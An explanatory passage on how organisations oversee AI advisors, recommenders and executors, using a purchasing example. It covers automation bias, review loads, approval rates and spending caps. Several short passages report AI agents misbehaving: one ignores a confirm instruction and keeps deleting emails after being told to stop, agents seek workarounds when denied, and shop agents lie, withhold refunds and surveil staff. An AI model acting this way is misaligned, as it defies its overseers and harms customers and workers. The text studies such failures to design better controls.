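*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure people's reliance on advice, defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. In over 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input.

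People and AI together did better than either alone when the people were better at the task, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. In one set of experiments, people identified birds with 81% accuracy and an AI system with 73%, and together they reached 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were 55% accurate, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. If so, people are least able to improve on an AI advisor's accuracy at tasks they do poorly, which are the tasks where a company most needs the advice.

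These experiments mostly used older kinds of AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, using an almost entirely different set of studies (1,955 results from 420 papers). The pattern was similar. People with AI beat people alone by 0.53, but fell short of the better of the two by 0.35. The second figure is less certain because only 171 results included a test of the AI alone. AI agents also searched for the papers, read them and extracted the data, and people checked only 30 papers at each step. Combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, though the analysis cannot show that dividing the work caused the improvement.

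*AI Consilium* (2026), which tests language models as sources of second opinions, summarises two randomised trials by Goh and colleagues that gave some doctors access to GPT-4. In the first, access did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 alone did well. In the second, on patient care after diagnosis, doctors with GPT-4 scored higher but took longer than doctors without it.

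Under-reliance explains part of the shortfall. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 41,000 human decisions from ten datasets, on subjects from skin cancer to fake videos. When people disagreed with an AI system that was right, they switched to its answer only 34% of the time. When they were right and the system was wrong, they kept their answer 80% of the time. Given how often each kind of disagreement occurred, people's final answers were correct roughly 82% of the time when the AI was right (c) and 45% of the time when it was wrong (w). Overall accuracy is about 74%, compared with 77% for the AI alone.

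Averages also hide large differences between people. In 2021 Philip Meissner and Christoph Keding reported a study of 140 senior US executives in *The Human Factor in AI-Based Decision-Making*, published in MIT Sloan Management Review. All the executives were told that an AI system had recommended the same investment in a new technology. Some were willing to invest up to 18% more than others, depending on their style of decision-making, so a company cannot predict the effect of an AI advisor from its advice alone. Meissner and Keding divided the executives into sceptics, who preferred to keep control, interactors, who treated the advice as one input among several, and delegators, who largely handed the decision over and might use the advice as insurance against blame. The investment was hypothetical, as the trade news site CIO Dive noted, and had no known right answer, so the study cannot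 show which group decided best.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. It leads to errors of commission, in which someone acts on wrong advice, such as by ordering from a recommended supplier that has gone bankrupt. It also leads to errors of omission, in which someone misses a problem, such as a shortage, because the machine did not flag it.

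Experience gives only a little protection against wrong AI advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms after seeing suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build confidence, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. Among very experienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 82% to 46%.

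Training does not remove the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each physician diagnosed six fictional patients and could consult advice from ChatGPT. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six pieces of advice. This group scored 73%, against 85% for the group with error-free advice, and the gap was 14 points after statistical adjustment. The advice was optional, but about 70% of participants used it, according to NEJM Clinician. Advice that is wrong half the time is unusually bad, so the trial shows how vulnerable doctors are to errors but does not measure the harm in ordinary use.

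Evidence from real clinics is more reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in which some specialists received AI reports before seeing patients. An algorithm did little better than chance at telling these specialists' clinical notes from those of specialists without reports. There were also no significant differences in diagnoses, tests or treatment plans. This is evidence against wholesale copying of the AI reports, but a comparison of overall patterns could miss an occasional doctor who followed a serious error.

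### Persuasion by advisors

An advisor that can hold a conversation may also persuade people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and almost 19,000 conversations. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system that was trying to persuade them, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters helped choose the topics and could win up to £1,000. They shifted opinion by 8.3 points compared with a neutral chat, and AI shifted it by 4.6 points more than they did.

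Eight hours of coaching, including practice against the AI, did not close the gap. It disappeared only when the researchers limited the AI to messages of about 55 words at human typing speed. Without these limits, the AI's messages averaged 294 words and appeared almost at once. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted its persuasiveness better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants' sense that the other party had made things up was almost unrelated to the share of claims that were inaccurate.

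AI was also better at raising donations. Participants talked to an AI system or a professional fundraiser, then could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, AI raised donations by 21 pence and the fundraisers by about 7 pence. Most of the effects faded. After five to ten months, the AI's effect on political opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and there was no detectable effect on a new donation decision after about four and a half months.

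Hackenburg and colleagues instructed their systems to persuade strangers, so the results apply more directly to a supplier's sales chatbot than to the manufacturer's advisor, which should help its manager choose well. Still, a fast, detailed case for one option could sway the manager through the number of claims it contains. Even if the effect later faded, it could change her decision by lasting until she placed the order. A company could ask for short comparisons with a few checkable claims, although the experiments did not test this in purchasing.

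### Testing the remedies

Explanations are the most common remedy for poor use of advice, but the evidence for them is mixed. Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant average effect in 2024, while their 2026 analysis found that people gained more from generative AI when it gave explanations. In the radiology experiment, step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy by 12.2 percentage points compared with no AI help and by 7.2 points compared with a diagnosis alone. Part of this gain may have come from better advice, since GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it set out its reasoning and 75% when it gave only a diagnosis. The advantage was no longer significant when Spitzer and colleagues looked only at cases where all the versions were right or all were wrong.

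A list of five possible diagnoses did worse, even though it seems to leave a doctor more choice. Radiologists who saw the list followed the model's top suggestion in 63% to 80% of cases where it was wrong, compared with 25% to 31% for a bare diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list can seem complete and discourage people from considering other possibilities. The manufacturer's advisor could have the same effect if it compares five orders but leaves out the best one.

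An explanation can raise people's accuracy without helping them spot errors. If an advisor is right 75% of the time, a person who accepts 80% of its advice indiscriminately will be right 65% of the time. Accepting 90% raises this to 70%, although the person also follows more wrong advice. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern among 240 people judging used-car prices. The AI based its advice on photographs and technical specifications, and some participants could see what it had concluded from each. Seeing the two conclusions led people to follow the advice more when the conclusions agreed, but made no difference when they disagreed. By design, the advice was right 75% of the time in both cases, so agreement was not a sign of better advice. Explanations separately improved accuracy, but they also led people to follow the advice more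 whether it was right or wrong.

According to research summarised in *Trusting the Tool* (2026), explanations work better when they make checking an answer easier than working it out from scratch. A link to a supplier's delivery record does this, unlike a fluent paragraph about the supplier's reliability. In another trial that *AI Consilium* describes, biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not restore their accuracy.

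Confidence figures had no significant average effect in the 2024 meta-analysis either, but a warning about the particular case may do more. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi et al., 2026) tested such warnings with 72 physicians trained in AI. All of them could consult ChatGPT on six cases, three of which contained planted errors. Half also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating and a traffic light based on the average judgment of three other AI models. This half scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other half. The trial tested these measures together, so it cannot show which one helped. The warnings also depend on the other models detecting the errors, which they may not do if they are prone to the same ones.

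*Trusting the Tool* notes that asking people to decide before they see the advice reduces over-reliance. But people who have committed to an answer may ignore good advice. Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which diagnostic suggestions helped doctors who had not yet formed a hypothesis but did little for those who had. Deciding first tends to raise w and lower c in the formula, so it suits an unreliable advisor better than an accurate one.

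Berger and colleagues propose a way to keep the first judgment independent without letting it block good advice. A person and an AI system decide separately. If they agree, their answer stands. If not, a second person who has not seen the advice breaks the tie. Using existing data, they calculated that this method would be 4.45 percentage points more accurate than giving people advice. The second person would be needed in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the task. The method did worse when the AI was wrong, because the second person often made the same mistake. It also gives the AI more authority than an advisor has, since its agreement with the first person decides the case.

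An AI advisor can also withhold advice in some cases. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, had people make a series of personal finance decisions. One group received advice every time, while the other received none in some randomly chosen cases. Withholding advice made people who considered themselves experts more willing to accept the advice they did get, apparently because they had less of it to evaluate. It tended to have the opposite effect on people who felt less expert. An experienced purchasing manager might therefore benefit from an advisor that comments only on unusual orders, while a new buyer could find the missing advice unsettling.

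The effort it takes to disagree with the AI also matters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed labels suggested by an AI system and corrected fewer mistakes when a correction took extra work. If the manager can accept the advisor's supplier with one click but must fill in a form to choose the other, the company has made it harder for her to use her own judgment.

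## AI that recommends a decision for approval

A recommender gives the purchasing manager a complete order, such as 800 units from the faster supplier for delivery on Friday, whereas an advisor leaves her to write the order herself. She can approve the recommended order by pressing a button that sends it, or she can edit or reject it. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026), a proposed set of rules for work that people share with AI agents, also lets a reviewer abstain or escalate the matter.

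*PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes software for scientific computing that offers both roles as settings. At "assist", the agent proposes changes and the user applies them. At "approve", the agent makes the changes itself, but the user must confirm the more consequential ones.

When an AI recommends a decision for approval, the manager has to write an order only if she disagrees, whereas with an AI advisor she has to write one whether or not she follows the advice. Because the recommending AI gives her a single proposal, she has to think of the alternatives herself.

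### Approval, veto and flagging

Organisations can connect a recommender to its reviewer in three ways. Under prior approval, which is level 5 of Sheridan and Verplank's scale, an order waits until the reviewer approves it. Under a veto with a deadline, which is level 6, the order goes out unless the reviewer vetoes it in time. Under flagging, a set of rules or a second AI model sends most orders straight out and refers the rest to the reviewer. The system is a recommender for every order only under prior approval. In the other two designs, it is a bounded executor for any order that goes out unread.

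Suppose the system produces 400 orders a day and the manager can check 120 of them properly. Under prior approval, 280 orders are still waiting at the end of the first day and 1,400 at the end of a five-day week, unless she approves some without reading them. Under a veto, 280 orders go out unchecked each day. Prior approval therefore suits orders that are expensive to undo, such as custom-made parts, while a veto suits urgent orders that the company can cancel cheaply.

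A veto also has to stop the action when someone uses it. Yan (2026) recounts in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* how a safety researcher told an AI agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her inbox without confirming, and did not stop when she told it to. The manufacturer would be safer if it held orders until the deadline in a queue that the recommender does not control.

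*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a common three-step way to flag actions for human approval. Rules first block dangerous actions, then approve low-risk ones, and a person decides the rest. The rules classify actions by how reversible they are and how much damage they could do. If they wrongly class an action as low-risk, nobody reviews it.

Checking some unflagged cases as well makes the process less dependent on how accurately the AI sorts cases. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated reviews of payments under SNAP, the US food assistance programme. When the AI flagged only 60% of the errors it could detect, 17 jurisdictions reached their accuracy target by reviewing only flagged cases, and 25 reached it by adding ordinary reviews.

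People may approve an action they should block, even when a model has flagged it. Yan had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an AI assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who reviewed every action blocked 59.6% of those seven. Others reviewed only the ten actions that an AI model had flagged, which included all seven of these. They blocked 53.9% of the seven and approved the rest, so they did nearly as well with fewer interruptions.

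A third group first set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. This group blocked about 40% of the excessive actions, the smallest share of any group. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most decisions, and they then approved two-thirds of the excessive actions they were asked about.

### The review load

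If an AI makes 400 proposals a day, reviewing them at 3 minutes each takes 20 hours. One reviewer with 6 hours a day has 54 seconds for each proposal. Assume that 2% of the proposals, or eight a day, are wrong, and that a reviewer catches 60% of errors with 3 minutes per proposal but only 20% with 54 seconds. The shorter review time then doubles the number of missed errors, from 3.2 to 6.4 a day.

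The company could employ four reviewers, which would allow 3 minutes for each proposal. Alternatively, its one reviewer could check 120 proposals properly and approve the rest unchecked. If she picks the 120 at random, they will contain 2.4 errors on average, of which she catches 1.4. The other 6.6 pass, so she does slightly worse than by skimming everything. Checking 120 flagged proposals catches more errors than skimming only if those proposals contain more than a third of the errors. If they contain six of the eight, she catches 3.6 and 4.4 pass.

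A more accurate recommender also helps. If 1% of 400 proposals are wrong, a reviewer who skims them all and catches 20% of the errors approves an average of 3.2 wrong proposals, as many as a careful reviewer approves when 2% are wrong.

Accuracy alone does not show how much review a system needs, because some systems' errors are easier to predict. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's. With 400 proposals a day, that would mean reviewing 157 for the first system and 118 for the second. A single reviewer who takes 3 minutes over each could manage 118 but not 157.

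### How people approve in practice

The most detailed evidence on approval comes from software development, where AI agents are most common. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined Claude Code, the company's programming agent, which at the time asked for approval of each action by default. The study sampled 500,000 Claude Code sessions and 998,481 actions by agents using Anthropic's models through the company's public interface. Its figures on experience cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025.

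Users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.

Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when necessary, which resembles a veto. That is plausible, but the interruption rate does not show whether people step in at the right moments. The most common reason for interrupting was to provide missing technical context or corrections (32%), while 17% of interruptions happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks that need more help. Programmers can test code before they release it, so supervising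 this way may be harder in other fields.

Later figures from the same company suggest that many approvals involve little checking. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of permission requests. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, the company replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. 13.6% of testers refused it, fewer than the 20% assumed for the hurried reviewer. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

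Anthropic published these results to support a new default, in which an automated check reviews each action and blocks risky ones. The check stopped 89% of the same dangerous commands. If it blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent goes back to asking the user for approval. The company had an interest in the result, and the testers were not working on their own code, so they had less to lose than most users. Still, one would expect a steep fall over a session if people tire of answering.

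*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of AI agents mishandling files and found that similar problems with user review contributed to 105 of the incidents. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the approval request did not make clear what the action would do; some involved both. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust. A company that loosens its controls because staff approve everything could therefore be misreading those approvals.

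In other settings, people check more. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports that in pilot projects where AI drafted replies to patients' messages, clinicians used few of the drafts and edited nearly all of those they sent. *For the record*, a review of software that drafts clinical notes, cites a study in which human review reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. Reviewers had more trouble noticing omissions. Such checking is slow. In simulations, clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft.

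*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested AI assistance for people reviewing requests for default judgments, which are court rulings against someone who has not responded to a lawsuit. Reviewers caught most of the wrong recommendations but accepted some. They had a defined list of requirements to check, whereas a programmer in the middle of a project sees a stream of brief interruptions.

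### When output grows faster than review

Companies often adopt AI to produce more, and somebody then has to review what it produces. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. It analyses 196,212 pull requests, which are proposed code changes that a colleague normally reviews before the company adopts them. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of completed pull requests per engineer within a year.

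By April 2026, the average active developer was writing 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025. The company's total volume had grown 3.1-fold, but the number of reviewers had grown only 1.5-fold, so each had about twice as much to review.

| Share of pull requests that received | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | About 39% | About 21% |
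| Human approval without comment | About 50% | About 50% |
| An automated AI review | About 19% | About 84% |

The typical reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month while roughly doubling the number they approved without comment. Reviewers seem to have had a fixed amount of attention, and additional work received either approval without comment or no human review.

He and colleagues found no sign that code quality fell sharply. Developers did not reverse a larger share of changes or need disproportionately more follow-up fixes. But these measures can miss security flaws and code that is hard to maintain. The company was also unusually keen on AI and did not limit what developers could spend on the tools. The results could be due to better AI reviews or to good luck, so they do not show that human review was unnecessary.

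Evidence on how people review AI-assisted code in public software projects is mixed. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests made by people working with AI closed without explicit review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) compared review rates across 224 organisations and found that people typically reviewed AI-assisted changes less often, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappeared after weighting by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific contributors account for it. Reviewing AI-generated code may also take longer. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis in which AI-generated code needed 11.8% more rounds of review than code written by people. A study by He and colleagues found no increase in rounds, but AI-written changes took about 20% longer to get from first human review to adoption.

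Using AI to review AI's work does not necessarily solve the problem of rising review volume. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) surveyed and interviewed developers and found no sign that those who used AI for reviews avoided it. The interviews suggested that people often turned to AI reviews because they were already overloaded.

### What a reviewer needs

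A reviewer first needs the power to refuse. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that overriding a system must not harm a reviewer's career, as it can when managers judge staff by how many cases they process. The system must also be unable to work around a refusal. *Let the Agent Do It?* notes that agents are designed to look for another route when a user denies permission. If the manager rejects an order for 800 units, the system should not be able to submit two orders for 400 instead.

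Reviewers also need enough time for each proposal, which depends on the number of proposals as much as on the length of the working day. An AI system can reduce the number by asking for approval of a whole plan before the work starts. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes systems that do this instead of requesting approval for each step. Claude Code users reject 39% of plans, compared with 3% of individual requests. These rejections suggest that people read the plans, although some probably reflect a preference for another approach. The manufacturer's manager could approve a weekly purchasing plan and then check only the orders that depart from it.

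The reviewer also needs information that does not come from the system. If the system proposes 800 units because it misread the stock count, its summary will repeat the mistake, so the manager needs the count from the warehouse.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an auditor only the totals. The agent copies detailed invoice data into a file and asks to send the file to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name looks ordinary, so the user cannot see the problem from the request alone. In the paper's experiment, 80 volunteers, each shown one of four displays, made 960 decisions about requests in email, shared documents and procurement. Half of the requests broke a restriction the user had set.

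| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Those details, the user's restriction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with the combined effect spelled out | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

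The facts came from a separate record of the agent's actions rather than from its own account. Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more information. Spelling out the effect may have helped further, but that difference could be due to chance. Reviewers also became slightly more likely to refuse legitimate requests. The volunteers may have been unusually alert because half of the requests were unsafe. A reviewer who sees one error in 50 has less reason to expect another.

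Recorded reasons help a company learn why its reviewers agree or disagree with recommendations. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends asking for reasons for approvals as well as refusals, which also keeps approval from being easier than refusal. *CHAP* separates changes that refine a decision from those that replace it. If the manager keeps correcting delivery instructions, the system may need a better template, but if she keeps changing the supplier, it is making the wrong choice. Writing a reason for each of 400 approvals would take hours, so the manufacturer might ask for reasons only on large orders and a random sample of others.

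### Reading the override rate

The override rate, the share of proposals that a reviewer changes or rejects, means little unless the company knows how many proposals are wrong. Suppose a reviewer sees 400 proposals a day and overrides 0.4% of them, or 1.6 on average. If eight a day are wrong, she is missing four out of five errors. If only 1.6 are wrong, she may be catching them all. The 97% approval rate in Claude Code is similarly hard to interpret, since most of the requests were probably safe.

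A high override rate does not prove good oversight either, as *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) points out. *EduPanel* (2026) reports a test in which experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos. They caught 44% of the errors that researchers had planted and wrongly disputed 10% of correct ratings. At those rates, the manufacturer's reviewer would override about 43 proposals a day, of which only three or four would be wrong.

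Planting errors is the most direct way to tell whether a reviewer approves proposals because they are good or because she checks them poorly, since the company knows the right answer. It could insert one false order a day, such as an order to a supplier that has closed, and block it if the reviewer approves it. If she catches 12 in 20 working days, her estimated catch rate is 60%, though the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 80%. The planted errors should vary in difficulty, because a test with only glaring mistakes would make the reviewer look better than she is. In the *EduPanel* test, experts caught 55% of the largest errors but only 29% of the smallest.

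The company can also have a second person re-examine a random sample of approved orders without knowing what the first reviewer decided. If there are eight wrong proposals a day and the first reviewer catches 20% of them, a sample of 250 approved orders would contain about four errors, compared with none if the reviewer caught them all. This method also finds kinds of errors that nobody thought to plant, if the second person has enough time and independent information to recognise them.

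Records of how reviewers work can show where to look first for approvals given without checking. *Measuring What Matters* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI that helps people search for homes, treats a high acceptance rate and little use of explanations, when they occur together, as a warning that people are not verifying recommendations. For the manufacturer, the equivalent would be a manager who approves nearly every order within a few seconds and never opens the stock records. Speed alone would be weaker evidence, because an experienced buyer may need only a few seconds to recognise a routine order for screws.

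## AI that acts, within limits or towards a goal

A bounded executor sends orders without waiting for approval, so people find its mistakes only after the orders have gone out. The company has to limit the damage in advance by restricting what the system can do, and be ready to notice and undo mistakes quickly. An autonomous executor chooses more of its own steps, which makes this preparation harder.

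### Limits on a bounded executor

Many companies keep a table of signing powers, which lists the commitments each person may make on the company's behalf. The manufacturer's table might let a buyer sign orders of up to 10,000 euros and reserve larger ones for the purchasing manager. The company could start with the buyer's entry when setting limits for an ordering system, but the system needs more limits than the buyer does.

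| Limit | A human buyer | The ordering system |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted actions | Whatever the job normally involves | Creating and cancelling orders for listed components |
| Counterparties | Approved suppliers, with some discretion | Two approved suppliers, delivering only to the factory |
| Cap per action | 10,000 euros an order | 10,000 euros an order |
| Cap per period | Often only the department's budget | 50,000 euros a month |
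| Time limit | Until she changes jobs | 90 days, unless the manager renews it |
| Credentials | Her own login and signature | Its own login, which works only for the permitted actions |
| Escalation | When she has doubts | When a price is over 10% above the last one, or stock counts disagree |
| Log | Order files and emails | Every order and the data behind it, in a record the system cannot edit |
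| Rollback | She phones the supplier | A tested procedure for cancelling orders and restoring records |

The buyer's limits are vaguer because the company relies on her common sense. It also relies on her being slow. Software can place 16 orders in seconds, whereas a buyer who takes half an hour over each would need about a working day, and a colleague would probably ask why she was buying so much.

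Buyers and AI systems may also split orders for different reasons. A buyer who divides a 30,000-euro purchase into three to stay under her cap knows she is breaking the rules, while an ordering system might place the same three orders because three deliveries suit its stock plan. A rule that adds up all orders for the same component over a week would catch both.

Escalation conditions should not depend entirely on the system's own judgment. A system told to ask the manager when it is unsure will not ask if it confidently misreads a price list. A separate program that compares each price with the previous one would still stop the order.

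Limiting an AI's credentials also gives more protection than written instructions. Willison, in *Project Vend*, quotes an instruction to an AI shopkeeper that ran a vending business in Anthropic's office not to order far more than the machine could hold. Such an instruction cannot block a large order. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), the company also gave the shopkeeper no access to payments, so it had to check with a person before buying anything. It was therefore a recommender for stock purchases, although it set its own selling prices.

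Technical controls are especially important because frontier AI agents exceeded their authorised scope in several incidents in 2026.

An ordering system should also have its own login. If it uses the manager's, it gains her higher spending limit, and the log cannot show whether she or the system placed an order.

### How much a fault can cost

Suppose the ordering system starts reading boxes as single units and places unnecessary orders of the largest size it can. The most it could commit the company to spending is:

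Exposure = cap per order × orders per hour × hours until someone stops the system

Suppose a fault makes the system place 6 wrong orders an hour at 10,000 euros each. If the manager finds the fault after 8 hours, the wrong orders total 480,000 euros, even though each one complies with the cap per order. A monthly cap of 50,000 euros stops the system after 5 orders, or about 50 minutes. Without the monthly cap, the manager would have to find the fault within that time to limit the wrong orders to the same amount.

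The monthly cap works only if the company defines it carefully. If it resets on the first of the month, a faulty system that starts ordering late on the 31st can commit 100,000 euros in one night. A cap on any 30 consecutive days avoids this. The cap should also count orders when the system places them. If it counts only paid invoices and suppliers allow 30 days for payment, the system could keep ordering for weeks before the cap had any effect. Three copies of the system with separate caps could spend 150,000 euros between them, so all copies should share one cap.

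Exposure is the most the company could commit, and its actual loss may be much smaller. If the supplier charges 500 euros per cancellation, cancelling five wrong orders costs 2,500 euros and cancelling 48 costs 24,000. Orders for custom-made parts may be impossible to cancel, so the company might set a lower cap for them.

A cap can also block orders the factory needs. If normal spending is 45,000 euros a month, one large but legitimate order could use up the remaining 5,000 euros and leave the system unable to buy anything else. An alert at 40,000 euros would give the manager time to raise the cap or place the next orders herself.

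### What money caps miss

An agent can do serious harm without spending anything, for example if the ordering system deletes the supplier records. The company can limit this harm by letting the system read the records but not delete them, capping how many it may change in a day, and keeping backups that the system cannot access.

Promises also cost nothing at first. In Anthropic's shop, an employee proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance. The AI shopkeeper and the AI "chief executive" that supervised it were both ready to agree. The draft terms covered 400 pounds of onions at $0.65 a pound, and the shop would pay the difference if the market price rose. If the price had reached $1.65 in January, the shop would have owed $400. Another employee then pointed out that a US law of 1958 bans such contracts for onions.

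A manufacturer's AI system could promise a customer delivery by Friday, which would expose the company to a penalty if the parts arrive late. The company could require a person to approve any promise that isn't on a standard list.

A cap can make bad behaviour look like good management. AP's *The barista is human but an AI agent runs this experimental Swedish cafe* (2026) reports that an agent in an earlier vending-machine simulation promised customers refunds it never paid, and gave suppliers false information about competitors' prices to get better terms. Both practices would have improved the agent's cash balance.

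Other harms fall on people outside the transaction. The OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026), a machine-written entry in a database of AI incidents, reports that the AI manager of a San Francisco store made false statements about the store, surveilled employees and tried to hire someone in Afghanistan. The AI manager of a Stockholm café often messaged staff outside working hours, which breaches Swedish workplace norms. Emrah Karakaya, an industrial economist, asked AP who would be to blame if a customer there got food poisoning. A budget does not settle that question, because the harm to the customer could far exceed what the café spent on the food.

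### From limits to goals

People tell a bounded executor which actions it may take, whereas they give an autonomous executor a goal and some constraints and let it work out the actions. For example, the manufacturer's operations director might ask the system to keep the component available on 98% of working days, using approved suppliers. The system then decides when to order and how much, and might build up stock before a supplier's holiday without anyone suggesting it. An autonomous executor can still have spending caps and restricted credentials, so the two roles differ by degree.

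Because nobody approves the individual steps, much of the oversight has to happen during design. A poorly chosen goal can lead to bad decisions even if the system works as designed. For example, the easiest way to meet an availability target is to hold far too much stock. If the factory uses 740 units a month at 10 euros each, a year's supply ties up 88,800 euros. The director therefore needs to limit the value of the stock as well. Before the system places real orders, she can test it on past sales, including months with unusual demand or a failed delivery.

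Once the system is running, someone has to monitor it, and checking only the target may reveal a problem too late. Suppose the component is actually available on only 90% of days. If each day is independent, there is still about a 39% chance that it will be unavailable on at most one day in a month of 20 working days, so a manager who looks only at availability could easily think the system was close to its target. Shortages also tend to last several days, which makes a single month even less informative. Stock levels, the pace of spending and the share of orders going to each supplier can reveal a problem earlier.

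In an audit, someone who did not design the system examines a sample of its decisions after it has acted, compares the log with suppliers' records, and asks whether the goal still suits the business. An audit cannot prevent the mistakes it finds, but it can reveal slow changes that no alert covers, such as growing dependence on one supplier.

### When a person only monitors

Organisations that rely on monitoring assume that a person can take over when something goes wrong. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) questioned this assumption in *Ironies of Automation*, which drew mainly on industrial plants and aircraft. She observed that designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to an operator, who must watch the system and step in when it fails.

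Bainbridge argued that this arrangement weakens the skills it depends on. People lose physical skills they don't use, and they remember knowledge better when they use it often. They also learn how a process behaves by controlling it and seeing the results. After a long period of monitoring, an experienced operator may therefore perform like an inexperienced one. Yet she has to take over in unusual conditions, which require more skill than routine work.

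The operator will probably not be paying close attention either. Bainbridge cited research showing that even motivated people cannot watch effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens. When the operator takes over, she needs to know what the process has been doing. Bainbridge noted that plant operators often arrived 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get a feel for this, but an emergency may not allow that much time.

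The problem may not show among the first people who monitor the system, because they learned by doing the work themselves. A purchasing manager who placed orders for ten years before the system took over may notice at once that a quotation looks wrong. Her successor might miss it, having perhaps never negotiated with a supplier.

One remedy Bainbridge suggested is for operators to practise, either by controlling the process for a short time in each shift or by training on a simulator. The purchasing manager could handle orders without the system one week in ten. The company would lose some efficiency in those weeks, and practice on ordinary orders would not fully prepare her for rare failures. Simulators have a similar limit, because nobody can simulate an unforeseen fault.

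Later evidence suggests that some skills last better than others. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots' instrument scanning and manual control were mostly intact, even when they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display and recognising failed instruments. The skills relevant to a purchasing manager are nearly all mental. More broadly, Onnasch and colleagues' findings support Bainbridge's concern, but Jamieson and Skraaning's do not.

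Designers can also reduce the need for a person to take over. If the new ordering system fails, the manufacturer could switch back to its old stock program. That would waste some money but keep the factory running while the manager investigates. This approach suits purchasing better than flying, because the manager usually has hours to respond. However, a fallback helps only if someone notices the failure. Automatic alarms can help, but Bainbridge asked who would notice if the alarms stopped working.

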